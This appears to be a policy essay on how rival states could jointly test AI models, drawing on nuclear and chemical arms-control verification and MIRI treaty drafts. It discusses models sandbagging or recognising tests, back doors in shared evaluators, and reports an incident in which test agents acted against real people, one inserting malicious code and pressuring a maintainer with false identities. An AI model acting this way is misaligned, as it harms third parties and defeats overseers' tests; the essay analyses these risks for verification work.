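The experiment ended the deadlock, although it did not show that CORRTEX was better. The White House declared that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators then wrote both methods into a protocol, and the treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. The last Soviet test had taken place seven weeks earlier, so the Americans never used the protocol on a Soviet explosion.

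Two methods are also more accurate than one if their errors are independent. When Z methods each have a margin of a factor K, van der Vink and Paine give the combined margin as

F = K^(1/√Z).

If two methods are each accurate to within a factor of two and their errors are independent, combining them narrows the margin to a factor of about 1.6. Combining three narrows it to about 1.5. Combining an American and a Chinese test of the same AI model would reduce random error in the same way, but it would not reduce errors that both tests share. For example, if the model deliberately underperformed on both tests, the results would be wrong even though they agreed.

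### Two sets of equipment

The 1990 protocol to the treaty, included in *Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), contains detailed rules for bringing instruments to a rival's test site. The host worried that the instruments would reveal secrets about the bomb's design as well as its yield, while the visitors worried that the host would tamper with the instruments.

The visitors first sent a sample set of equipment, and the host had 45 days to reject any component that was too intrusive or unsafe. Before the test itself, the visitors delivered two identical sets of the main equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one for use, added its own seals and kept the other to inspect for up to 30 days without the visitors present. The host first mixed the two sets of measuring cables and divided them again at random while the visitors watched. The host had an even chance of taking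 apart a set with a hidden listening device if the visitors had doctored one set, and was certain to do so if they had doctored both.

The rules for data were similar. After the explosion, the visitors made two identical copies of the recordings. The host chose one, and the visitors kept the other. The visitors had no access to their own recording equipment until the host returned it. The host's staff usually took the photographs the visitors requested, so that the visitors could not photograph anything else.

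An AI tester could use the same procedure for its questions. It would divide all of them at random into two sets. After publishing a commitment to the model's weights, the model's owner would choose one set to read, and the model would take the other. The owner could then check the questions for faults before accepting the score, without being able to retrain the model on them. The tester would lose half of its questions to this check in every round.

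Rivals have also let the inspected side supply the inspection equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over other members' territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before take-off, or supply its own aircraft.

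START I, the missile treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, dealt with a different kind of record, the telemetry that a missile transmits during a test flight, which includes measurements such as its acceleration. Each side could intercept the other's signals but could not interpret them if they were encrypted or if it did not know what each channel measured. The treaty banned encryption on most flights and required the testing state to hand over its recordings with the information needed to interpret them. The receiving state could compare the recordings with its own intercepts to see whether anything was missing. The AI equivalent would be the logs and transcripts of a test. But a rival would have no intercepts to compare them with, so the logs would have to come from a machine that both sides watched.

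### Samples, controls and tests of the testers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The United States, Russia, China and Iran are all members. OPCW inspectors divide every sample into eight portions. According to an OPCW description of sampling, the inspected state receives one as a reference, the inspectors use two on site, and they set five aside for analysis elsewhere. The American Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) gives a slightly different division, with four portions for analysis elsewhere and one in the joint custody of the inspectors and their hosts. In either version, a state that disputes a result can test its own portion of the sample, so an inspector who swapped a sample would risk exposure.

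Sample portions that leave the country go to at least two laboratories. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation does not disclose which laboratories work on which case. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes how a real sample arrives with a control and a blank in three containers without identification, so the laboratories do not know which one holds the real sample. A laboratory that wanted to protect or incriminate a state would have to work out which container came from the site, and a second laboratory would have to falsify its result in the same way.

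The controls caused a dispute in 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that a Swiss laboratory had also found traces of BZ, a different chemical weapon. The OPCW replied that its staff had put a precursor of BZ in the control sample. The control had worked as intended, but confidential results had reached Russia, which had a stake in the case and used them to cast doubt on the whole analysis.

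To join the OPCW's network, a laboratory has to pass proficiency tests, in which it receives samples and must identify chemicals known only to the organisers. Slides by Atas on a Turkish government website describe a test with six samples and a 15-day deadline, in which reporting a chemical that is not there is grounds for failing. To keep its status, a laboratory has to take a test at least once a year and have scored three As, or two As and a B, on its last three. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including two each in China, Russia and the United States and one in Iran. Four of the 29 are suspended.

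The Chinese, Russian and Iranian laboratories received an A in every test they took between 2023 and 2025. The only laboratories that received a C or a D in that period are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. This is decent evidence that the organisers grade fairly, since a biased Western organiser would hardly have given Japan and Poland lower grades than Iran.

One laboratory helps prepare the samples and another helps evaluate the answers, and these laboratories change from test to test. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, helped design and prepare the samples for the 56th test, according to its *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. Both Russian laboratories took that test and got As. The participants discussed a preliminary evaluation in February 2025 and then had two weeks to comment and say whether they accepted their grades (OPCW, 2025).

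This is the closest working arrangement to a secret test set that rivals take turns holding. It works partly because the secret has to last only a few weeks, the people who prepared the samples know the definite right answer, and the laboratories all want a high score. But the tests examine the laboratories rather than anybody's weapons, so a state gives up little by taking part.

AI institutes could copy this feature before any treaty exists. Someone would train a small model to hide a particular ability, send copies to American, Chinese and other institutes, and see which of them found it. UK AISI's auditing game, which compared ways of detecting sandbagging, could serve as a template. An institute that kept finding planted abilities would build a record that rivals could respect, and nobody would have to reveal a leading model or a real test.

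### A yes or no about a warhead

Inspectors under a treaty that limits warheads could measure a warhead's radiation to confirm that it is real, but a full measurement would also reveal much about its design. To prevent this, an information barrier encloses a detector and a small computer in a box and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The box would check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum.

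Another approach is to compare each object with a template, the radiation pattern of a reference warhead, but both sides have to believe that the reference is genuine. Inspectors can reduce the risk of a fake by picking the reference warhead at random from missiles in service, since a state is unlikely to rely on missiles with dummy warheads. A treaty on AI could similarly require a state to submit the model that its own agencies use every day, since the state would not want them to work with a deliberately weakened one.

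The host has to be sure that the information barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't show green regardless of what it measures. Designers therefore propose that both sides develop the device together and build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for use and takes the others away to dismantle. If the host doctors one of ten copies, the trick works only if the inspector picks that copy for use, which is a one-in-ten chance. If the host doctors two, the inspector is certain to take at least one of them home. The inspector has to choose before the measurement, because no host would let a device that had measured a warhead leave the country. The inspector chooses when the host has built the information barrier, whereas in the test-ban protocol the visitors supplied the equipment and the host chose.

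Picking at random helps only if the inspector can recognise a doctored box. Researchers at Princeton therefore built a prototype around a processor from 1975, whose roughly 3,500 transistors experts can check under a microscope. The Nvidia chip in the Google pilot has 80 billion transistors. An enclave does for a model roughly what an information barrier does for a warhead, but nobody could take its chip apart and confirm that it contained nothing extra.

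Information barriers also have a limited track record. The Trilateral Initiative ended without an agreement to use the technology. Britain and Norway jointly built a prototype and practised inspections with it, but they are allies, and Norway has no warheads. Inspectors have not yet used an information barrier under any treaty to confirm that a warhead is real.

### UNSCOM and the loss of trust

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. UNSCOM's inspectors supervised the destruction of hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme it had long denied.

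UNSCOM had few resources of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and often went on paying them, and the United States provided a U-2 spy plane. Iraqi officials kept moving documents and equipment before the inspectors arrived, apparently because they had advance warning. To learn how the concealment worked, UNSCOM began intercepting Iraqi communications with the help of national intelligence agencies. But some of the units that hid weapons material also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were valuable to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

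In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment and cover to listen to Iraqi military communications for its own purposes, partly without the commission's knowledge. The inspectors had left in December 1998, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and UNSCOM never returned. Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, and the reports gave other governments reason to believe the charge. The commission that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors directly. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that they receive none in return.

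UNSCOM sought the intercepts to overcome Iraq's advance warning, but this opened it to espionage. An international body that tested AI models would face a similar temptation. It would need specialists in hacking and weapons, many of whom work for intelligence agencies, and its logs would contain detailed information about a rival's best model. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this problem. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the inspectorate to give every member the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors, and allows members to refuse individuals. A host can therefore exclude known spies, but it can also exclude the inspectors it has most reason to fear.

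### Which safeguard answers which fear

Most of these procedures have a counterpart in AI testing, though usually a weaker one:

| Fear | Safeguard in arms control | Counterpart in AI testing | Weakness of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased tester | Two laboratories, blind controls, a reference portion for the inspected state | Tests by both states; testers who have found planted abilities | Both tests can share the same error |
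| A substituted sample | Seals of both sides, joint custody, a reference warhead picked at random | A commitment to the weights; the model that the state itself uses | The state can commit to a weakened model from the start |
| Espionage | A choice between identical sets, duplicate recordings, information barriers | An enclave that releases only the agreed result | Nobody can fully inspect a modern chip |
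| Advance warning | Inspections at short notice | New questions that arrive after the commitment | The model may recognise the test |

Of these safeguards, rivals have used short notice the least. The chemical weapons treaty allows any member to demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, with as little as 12 hours' warning, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. In the Joint Verification Experiment and under the protocol that followed, the host chose the date, and the visitors needed weeks to prepare. CORRTEX could measure only an explosion that the host had announced. Similarly, a test of declared AI models would not cover undeclared ones.

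### Where the analogy fails

A model is easier to handle than a chemical sample in one respect. A hash can prove that two copies of the weights are identical, whereas two portions of soil may differ. But OPCW inspectors can take soil to a foreign laboratory without giving that laboratory a weapon, while anyone who takes a copy of a model's weights has the model itself.

After an AI test, the developer may know the questions and can train the next version on them, whereas testing a chemical sample does not help anyone alter the rest of the chemical. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, while a nerve agent reacts the same way in every laboratory. Certificates also remain valid for less time for models than for weapons. Destroyed chemical agent stays destroyed and the yield of a past explosion cannot change, but a developer can retrain a model the day after it passes,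 or make it more capable by giving it new tools without changing its weights.

The precedents also rest on firmer science than AI testing does, though it is less firm than people sometimes assume. According to van der Vink and Paine, an error of one metre in the position of a CORRTEX cable can change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons for explosions near 150 kilotons. Analysts also have to choose which milliseconds of the recording to use. For an American explosion of 62 kilotons, one choice gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60. Prompts and software similarly change an AI model's score. But physicists knew from earlier explosions which choice was right, and they did not have to consider that the rock might mislead them, as an AI model might. AI evaluators have no comparable theory for estimating how much ability a test has missed.

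A laboratory can prove that a nerve agent is present by finding it in a sample. Verifying a treaty cap on AI would require something closer to proof of absence, which sampling cannot provide even for chemical weapons, because a clean soil sample shows only that the agent was not in that soil. The OPCW therefore combines sampling with declarations, records and factory visits. The equivalent for AI would be to combine tests with checks on chips and training.

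### What writers on AI verification conclude

Writers who favour cooperation usually stress that bitter rivals have cooperated before. Bucknall and colleagues, in their paper on geopolitical rivals, cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a case where technical cooperation helped arms control. They consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation on AI because it need not advance dangerous capabilities. They are warier of tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because secrets could leak, and they warn that a partner could plant a back door in jointly built infrastructure. Some draft treaties on AI also cite arms-control inspections as models.

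Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more doubtful, and regards the analogy as useful for methods but weak as a guide to strategy. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, since each side could destroy the other and neither expected that to change. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept limits. Daley also fears a vicious circle in which states restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave uncertainty, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes this problem worse because better analysis can extract more secrets from the same data, including data a state handed over years earlier.

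Daley's main historical example is the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismology alone could not settle the number, which also depended on how much risk each government would accept. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that the Reagan administration used the dispute over accuracy to delay a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this strategy because it could not detect secret tests. Both favoured a ban and worked for organisations involved in seismic monitoring in the Soviet Union, so they were not neutral. Still, a former Pentagon official described much the same strategy in 1988, shortly after leaving office. A government could similarly delay an AI agreement by insisting on a test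 that works only for models its rival has declared, or by demanding accuracy that no test can reach.

The history also gives limited support to Dong's hope that states can build the means of verification first and let trust follow. Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, a history that includes participants' recollections, calls the experiment a product of the thaw after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, so some political trust came first. The experiment then built more trust among the scientists. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist who took part, remembered it as the start of all their later collaboration. That goodwill also depended on politics. Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* records that the 30th anniversary, in 2018, passed in official silence on both sides.

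Daley nevertheless recommends joint technical tests before governments settle their positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades on methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Daley thinks there will not be that much time for AI and proposes short cycles of tests, perhaps unofficial at first. The Joint Verification Experiment went from agreement to first explosion in only eight months. But an AI company can release several models in that time, so the first results might describe a model that nobody uses any more.

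## Proposals for an international test holder or joint inspection teams

Researchers have begun to write rules for testing AI models under agreements between rival states, but no government has tried them. The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to superintelligent AI development. The halt is controversial, but MIRI's ideas on testing would apply just as well to a more modest agreement.

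### Ways to test a rival's model

Scher and Thiergart wrote the first of these proposals for MIRI in November 2024. They ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping an agreement, and they assume that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. They rate the feasibility of each approach and estimate how many years of development it needs:

| Approach | What happens | Feasibility | Years, from late 2024 |
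|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported results | The developer publishes its own scores | High | Under 1 |
| Repeated tests | Evaluators test the model again once it is in use and compare the scores | Medium | Under 1 |
| Audit trail | Signed records track every change to the model | Medium | 1–3 |
| Enclave | The test runs on a protected chip, using code both sides have approved | Medium | 1–4 |
| AI evaluator | A jointly built AI system tests the model and reports only the result | Medium | 1–4 |
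| Mutually trusted data centre | The test runs in a building that both sides believe is secure | Medium | 1–6 |

(The figures for the AI evaluator are for the wider category of AI systems that work on secret data and release only a harmless result.)

Self-reporting is easy, but Scher and Thiergart think it provides very little confidence on its own. Repeated tests are cheap and would expose a developer that had submitted a weakened model, but they require access to the model in use. Scher and Thiergart expect rival states to keep their best models for internal work, so the public versions would lag behind. They suggest an evaluator could instead use the accounts of the developer's employees, have its requests treated like any other user's, and watch for changes in the model.

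The double-blind test of a Google model took place 21 months after the estimate for enclaves, well within its range. But the test depended on Google's honesty, so it did not meet the standard Scher and Thiergart had in mind. They warned that if today's chips turn out to have unfixable flaws, secure testing between states could take several more years.

A mutually trusted data centre would rely less on chips than an enclave would. The two sides would limit how much information could leave the building and staff it with people who have little contact with the outside world. Evaluators could then train the model further or examine its internals, which is hard to arrange in an enclave because both sides have to approve the code beforehand. A data centre is therefore better suited to finding hidden abilities. The parties would still need an audit trail or a commitment to the weights to show that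 the right model had arrived.

International inspectors could also watch the developer's staff run the tests. The inspectors would need enough access to be sure which model was running, but that access could reveal a rival's secrets, which they would still know when they went home. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose an "evaluations bot", an AI system that the two states would design together. It would question the model, adapt to its answers and perhaps retrain it, and then report only the outcome. They think joint design would assure both states that the bot had no back door and was good enough for the job.

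That assurance seems too optimistic. In a later MIRI paper, Scher and other colleagues write that nobody can say with certainty why an AI system made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. If so, two governments could watch every step of the bot's training and still not know whether it would favour one of them. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge part of the problem, noting that a model capable enough for the work may not be trustworthy and that the bot would have to resist jailbreaks.

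They also suggest using intelligence services to find out whether a state is using far more capable models than the one it submitted. A powerful model would probably have visible effects on the economy. But they expect its use in AI research and cyber operations to be hard to detect, and the parties to a treaty would probably want to cap both.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. States could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would need approval and monitoring for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations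 to train, or about four times the upper limit.

Under Article XIII, an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body may require tests of any model that a state has declared and trained within the limits. It chooses the methods, and its officials run the tests at its facilities or at data centres it monitors. The results help it decide whether to change the limits, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a model trained right at the limit would match one that takes 27 times as many operations today. The draft restricts research to slow this progress, and the tests would help show whether the restrictions work. New prompting methods can also make an old model more capable, so the inspectorate may need to test it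 again.

This use of testing is cautious because a bad score would not by itself put a state in breach. A faulty test could lead the inspectorate to set a bad limit, but it could correct the limit later. The inspectorate would also have monitored the larger training runs, so it could follow a model from training to the test, making it harder for a state to substitute a different one. A state that wanted looser limits would still have a reason to sandbag, because it would benefit if its models looked weak.

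The draft is less clear about who may see the tests. Under Article XIII, officials of member states "may be informed which tests are conducted" and may receive a summary of the results. They get no access to another state's model unless its owner agrees. The inspectorate's head can release more detail, even to the public, if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. But Article X requires the inspectorate to support the United States' and China's own verification by giving them all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Read literally, this could give the two states with the strongest models the test questions and transcripts, the material that most needs to be kept from them.

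Scher and colleagues included the rule in Article X because they expect both governments to insist on doing their own analysis. An exception for questions still in use would probably resolve the conflict. The inspectorate could publish a commitment to each set of questions beforehand and hand over the set after retiring it.

A state that suspected a violation would notify the other state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If that did not settle the dispute, an Executive Council would take it up and could ask the inspectorate for more evidence and hold closed technical sessions. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which could include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

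The council can also order a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host must then grant access within 24 hours, and both the host and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so each could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote against it.

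### An agency on the IAEA model

The MIRI draft models its dispute rules and challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its channels for internal reporting draw on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, before the draft, the heads of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards.

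An agency of this kind would have permanent staff and a legal right of access. Scher and colleagues point out that IAEA employees face criminal penalties for leaks, and that the agency still publishes detailed reports despite its duty of confidentiality. Member states also give the IAEA intelligence, which led it to seek a special inspection in North Korea. An AI agency would need similar help to find undeclared models.

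The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply mainly to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to start with these two countries, since they have the most advanced models.

IAEA inspections also do not depend on secret questions, because knowing how inspectors weigh uranium does not change how much uranium a state has. A state that knows the questions on an AI test, however, can change its model's score. An international AI agency would therefore have to keep its tests secret from member states while employing their citizens. The proficiency tests for laboratories that check samples for chemical weapons are a closer precedent, but those tests have to stay secret for only a few weeks.

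### Which parts of a test rivals could share

In their paper on geopolitical rivals, Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical cooperation: verification methods, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. They consider verification methods and protocols the easier areas, but do not advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations.

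Sharing evaluations could benefit a state even if it never trains on leaked questions. A tester that explains its elicitation methods, the techniques it uses to get the best performance out of a model, also explains how to make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their models' standing instructions. A test of a dangerous skill can also help a state that wants to develop the skill, by letting it measure its progress.

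Testing a model's hacking ability may require details of a country's own computer networks. Joint exercises can also give foreign staff privileged access to the models and test machines, allowing them to tamper with both. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals begin with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would protect military secrets, but the United States and China would disagree about the correct answers to political questions, as with CAISI's count of Communist Party narratives.

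Test software is a better place to start. The allied institutes' first joint exercise used two such programs, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues think high-level frameworks like these reveal little about national infrastructure. Rivals could also study together how to detect contamination or calculate margins of error. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against back doors in verification software by developing it in public and paying people who find flaws. The two states would share their testing tools but keep their questions and best elicitation methods secret.

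### Five forms of custody

The proposals leave open who would actually hold the questions. Custody could take at least five forms:

| Who holds the test | Likeliest leak | What each side learns | Who settles a dispute | Hazardous or classified questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state tests the other | Questions to the tested state or weights to the tester, depending on whose machine runs the test | The tester sees every answer; the tested state learns what the tester tells it | Nobody, unless both agree to a retest | They stay at home only if the model comes to the tester |
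| An international body | Questions or model secrets from its staff to their home governments | Both receive the same summary | A council of member states | The body needs its own collection, which spies would want |
| A joint team, with half the questions from each state | Each state's half to its own developers | Both see the scores on both halves | The team compares the halves and opens disputed items | Each state leaves out its most sensitive items |
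| A neutral state | Questions from its institute to an ally or a spy | Both receive what the neutral state reports | The neutral state or a second laboratory | It needs experts and secure buildings of its own |
| An automated system | Secrets to anyone who knows of a flaw or back door | Both receive only the agreed result | A second run, with logs if the system keeps them | Nobody needs to read them during the test, but somebody has to check them beforehand |

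If each state tests the other's models, developers never face questions written by their own government, so the questions can leak only if someone steals them or the tester carelessly runs them on an insecure machine. This approach also needs no new institution. CAISI already tests Chinese models this way, and China could do the same with American open-weight models. But a government that wanted to accuse its rival could write a test to support the accusation, and the two governments would have no shared result to argue about.

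An international body would produce one result for everyone, but many people would have access to the questions. It could limit the effect of a leak by dividing the questions among its staff. If nobody sees more than a tenth of them, a leak by one person can raise the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent by at most five points. The full test could still leak from whoever assembles it or from the machine that runs it.

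Singapore would be an obvious candidate for neutral custody. Its institute has led joint exercises and tested a closed Google model with secret questions, and the country has hosted a contest with Chinese participants. Getting access to models would be difficult, however. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models that UK AISI had apparently not been able to test first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new leading model. If Washington makes a close ally wait, a neutral country could expect even less access unless a treaty guaranteed it.

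If software held the test questions, fewer people could leak them. An AI system could also write new questions during the test and delete them afterwards. But a system that can write good tests of hacking or biological weapons has dangerous abilities itself, and once the questions were deleted, nobody could check whether a disputed one was sound.

Under any of these arrangements, governments would probably keep their most dangerous questions out of the treaty test. The test would then have to measure a related skill, such as exploiting software flaws that the manufacturers have already fixed. This would make it less realistic, but two rivals could look at the questions together after a dispute.

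### An illustration with two states

A joint team with divided custody has an advantage that the other forms lack, because it can compare the two halves of the test to look for leaks. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that states A and B each supply 200 secret items of equal difficulty. A's model has a true accuracy of 50 per cent. A's developers have obtained 30 per cent of their own state's items and trained the model to answer all of them. By the inflation formula, the model's score on A's items is

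0.50 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.65,

while its score on B's items is still 0.50. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is

√(0.65 × 0.35/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200) ≈ 0.049.

The gap of 15 points is therefore about three standard errors. A model whose developers had seen none of the items would show a gap this large, in either direction, only about once in 400 tests. The leak also raises the combined score by only 7.5 points, rather than the 15 it would have added if A had supplied every item. Smaller leaks could easily escape notice. If A's developers had obtained only 10 per cent of the items, the gap would be five points, or about one standard error.

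The comparison fails if the halves are not equally hard. If A had simply written easier questions, an honest model could also score 65 per cent on A's half and 50 per cent on B's. The team can separate the two explanations by running both states' models on both halves:

| Explanation | A's model on A's items | A's model on B's items | B's model on A's items | B's model on B's items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
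| A's items leaked to A's developers | 65% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A's items are easier | 65% | 50% | 65% | 50% |

(B's model is honest and has the same true ability as A's.)

If the items are easier, both models gain. The team can therefore subtract the gap for B's model from the gap for A's model. The result is 15 points if there was a leak and zero if the items are just easier. But the second gap adds its own random error. If the two errors are independent, the standard error rises to about seven points, so the 15-point difference falls from three standard errors to about two. To get back to three, each state would have to supply about 400 items.

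The subtraction also doesn't show who cheated. If A's items were 15 points easier and B's developers had trained on 30 per cent of B's items, the result would again be 15 points. A third model could help, preferably one from a country outside the dispute whose developers had access to neither half. Its scores would show directly whether one half was easier.

Even then, a model may do better on its own country's questions for an innocent reason, such as the language or the textbooks its developers used. A large gap in scores would not prove cheating, but it would justify revealing some of the questions and examining the training data.

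A state under a cap wants a low score, so it might train its model to fail the leaked items. The model would then score 35 per cent on A's half and 50 per cent on B's, and the same comparison would reveal this. But if the state suppressed the model's ability in the whole subject, the model might score 30 per cent on both halves, and the comparison would not reveal the suppression. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test establishes only a lower bound on a model's ability. The parties would therefore need a separate check for hidden ability, for instance by training the model further under joint supervision.

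### Running tests safely and keeping them current

A test holder also has to contain the models it tests. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most they could do. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

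In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. An agent also left public messages telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. In a secret test, the model itself would be leaking information to later runs and to anyone else who read the messages.

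UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, about two months after the incident. If an international test holder had to stop for that long, states might release several models untested. An incident could also have worse consequences than it did in Britain. If a Chinese model attacked an American company during a treaty test, Washington might blame China, the test holder or both, so the parties would have to agree in advance who would be responsible. Cutting off internet access would reduce the risk, but it could also lower the scores, which would help a state that was over a cap.

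The test holder would need money and staff to write new tests continually. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest simulated network UK AISI had built. A test that the leading models have beaten could still show that a model was over a treaty cap, but it could no longer show how far over the cap those models were or which of them was ahead.

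### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about testing it together. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed, as reported in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical best practices rather than become an arms-control negotiation. They would exclude access to American models from the talks. That might make the talks easier, but it would rule out joint tests of the closed models that matter most.

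*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the wording that each government published after Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The two texts are nearly the same, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI. They establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted wording does not mention shared testing. However, a future test holder would need a quick way to warn both governments if a model got out of control during a test, and the channel could help with that.

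Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

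On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks come closest to shared testing, but the compact is still only a proposal. Britain wants to bring more countries into the discussion and plans to pursue the compact in 2027 as president of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.
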